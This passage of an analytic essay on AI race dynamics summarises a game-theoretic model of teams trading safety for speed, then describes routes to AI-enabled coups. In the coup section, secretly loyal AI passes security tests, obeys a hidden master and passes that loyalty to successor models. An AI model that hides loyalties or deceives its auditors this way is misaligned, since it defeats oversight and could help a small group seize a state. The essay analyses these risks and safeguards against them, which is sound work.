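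Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's travel restrictions on AI researchers and the American chip rule of November 2026 make their argument less convincing, although both could be part of ordinary economic competition.

These replies are stronger against an all-out race than against trying to keep a lead. If the United States slowed down by more than its four-to-eight-month lead without an agreement, Chinese developers could overtake it. Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a lead gives time to be careful, but the country has more of that time than any one company does. A company one or two months ahead of its domestic rivals can't pause for three months without falling behind them, so the government would have to make all of them pause together.

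### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

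Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than risk-taking.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* gains an extra *ε*/*µ* chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when

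*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore make everyone less careful.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks because they would otherwise have no chance of winning. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second. If its lead is Δ, its safety level is then Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

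The next table gives the chance of disaster for five companies in two countries that merge into two national teams, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas and a *µ* of 1.

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, enmity 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two national teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two national teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

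The percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Merging makes the race much safer if enmity stays the same. If merging also makes enmity two and a half times as high, the benefit disappears, and when all capabilities are public, the race becomes more dangerous than it was without merging. Governments that fear for their survival could plausibly have that much more enmity than companies competing for customers.

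Having fewer teams can increase the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a *µ* of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model also supports a good argument for merging. Suppose the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of its closest domestic rival and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese company, and everyone's capability is public. With a domestic enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. After the American companies merge, only the lead over China matters. Even if enmity towards China is 1, the safety level rises to 0.4/1, or 40%. An enforced safety law that applied to every American company could achieve much the same without a merger.

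In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. MAIM, however, depends on states knowing about rival projects so that they can deter them. The model leaves out sabotage and war, so it can't show whether the safety gained from secrecy outweighs the loss of deterrence. It also assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile and that a merged team is no more capable than a single company.

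### AI-enabled coups

A country could avoid both war and disaster and still lose its democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize a state:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Developers build AI that seems to serve its users but secretly obeys someone else. Military robots could pass every security test and then take part in a coup.
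- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power.

A head of government would find the first way easiest, because they already command the army and their main obstacle is people who might refuse an illegal order. They could replace those people with AI openly and gradually, presenting each purchase as modernisation. But they would need a developer willing to supply completely obedient AI, or the power to take over a developer that refused.

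A company's leaders have no army to automate, so to seize power they would depend on AI models that were secretly loyal to them and on exclusive access to advanced AI. They could sell such a model to the military and wait until the armed forces relied on it. If that model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The main obstacles would be employees, outside auditors and a government that could raid the company's offices. The leaders would be easiest to stop before the military depended on their systems, whereas a president could act with apparent legal authority from the start.

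A single national project would make a coup easier, as Hadshar and Davidson warned. But a president and the chief executive of an AI company could also conspire without a national project, with the president supplying the authority and the chief executive supplying the AI.

Safeguards against one kind of coup can make the other easier. If the government can inspect and retrain a company's models, the company will find it harder to hide a secret loyalty in them, but a president could use the same access to remove their refusal to break the law. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials distrusted the company's control over Claude, while the company worried about what the government might do with it.

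Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A company with a secretly loyal model would then control only part of the armed forces, and a president who wanted complete obedience would need several companies to agree. This safeguard requires at least two domestic companies with good enough models, so it works when a country's companies share the lead, but not when one company is far ahead.
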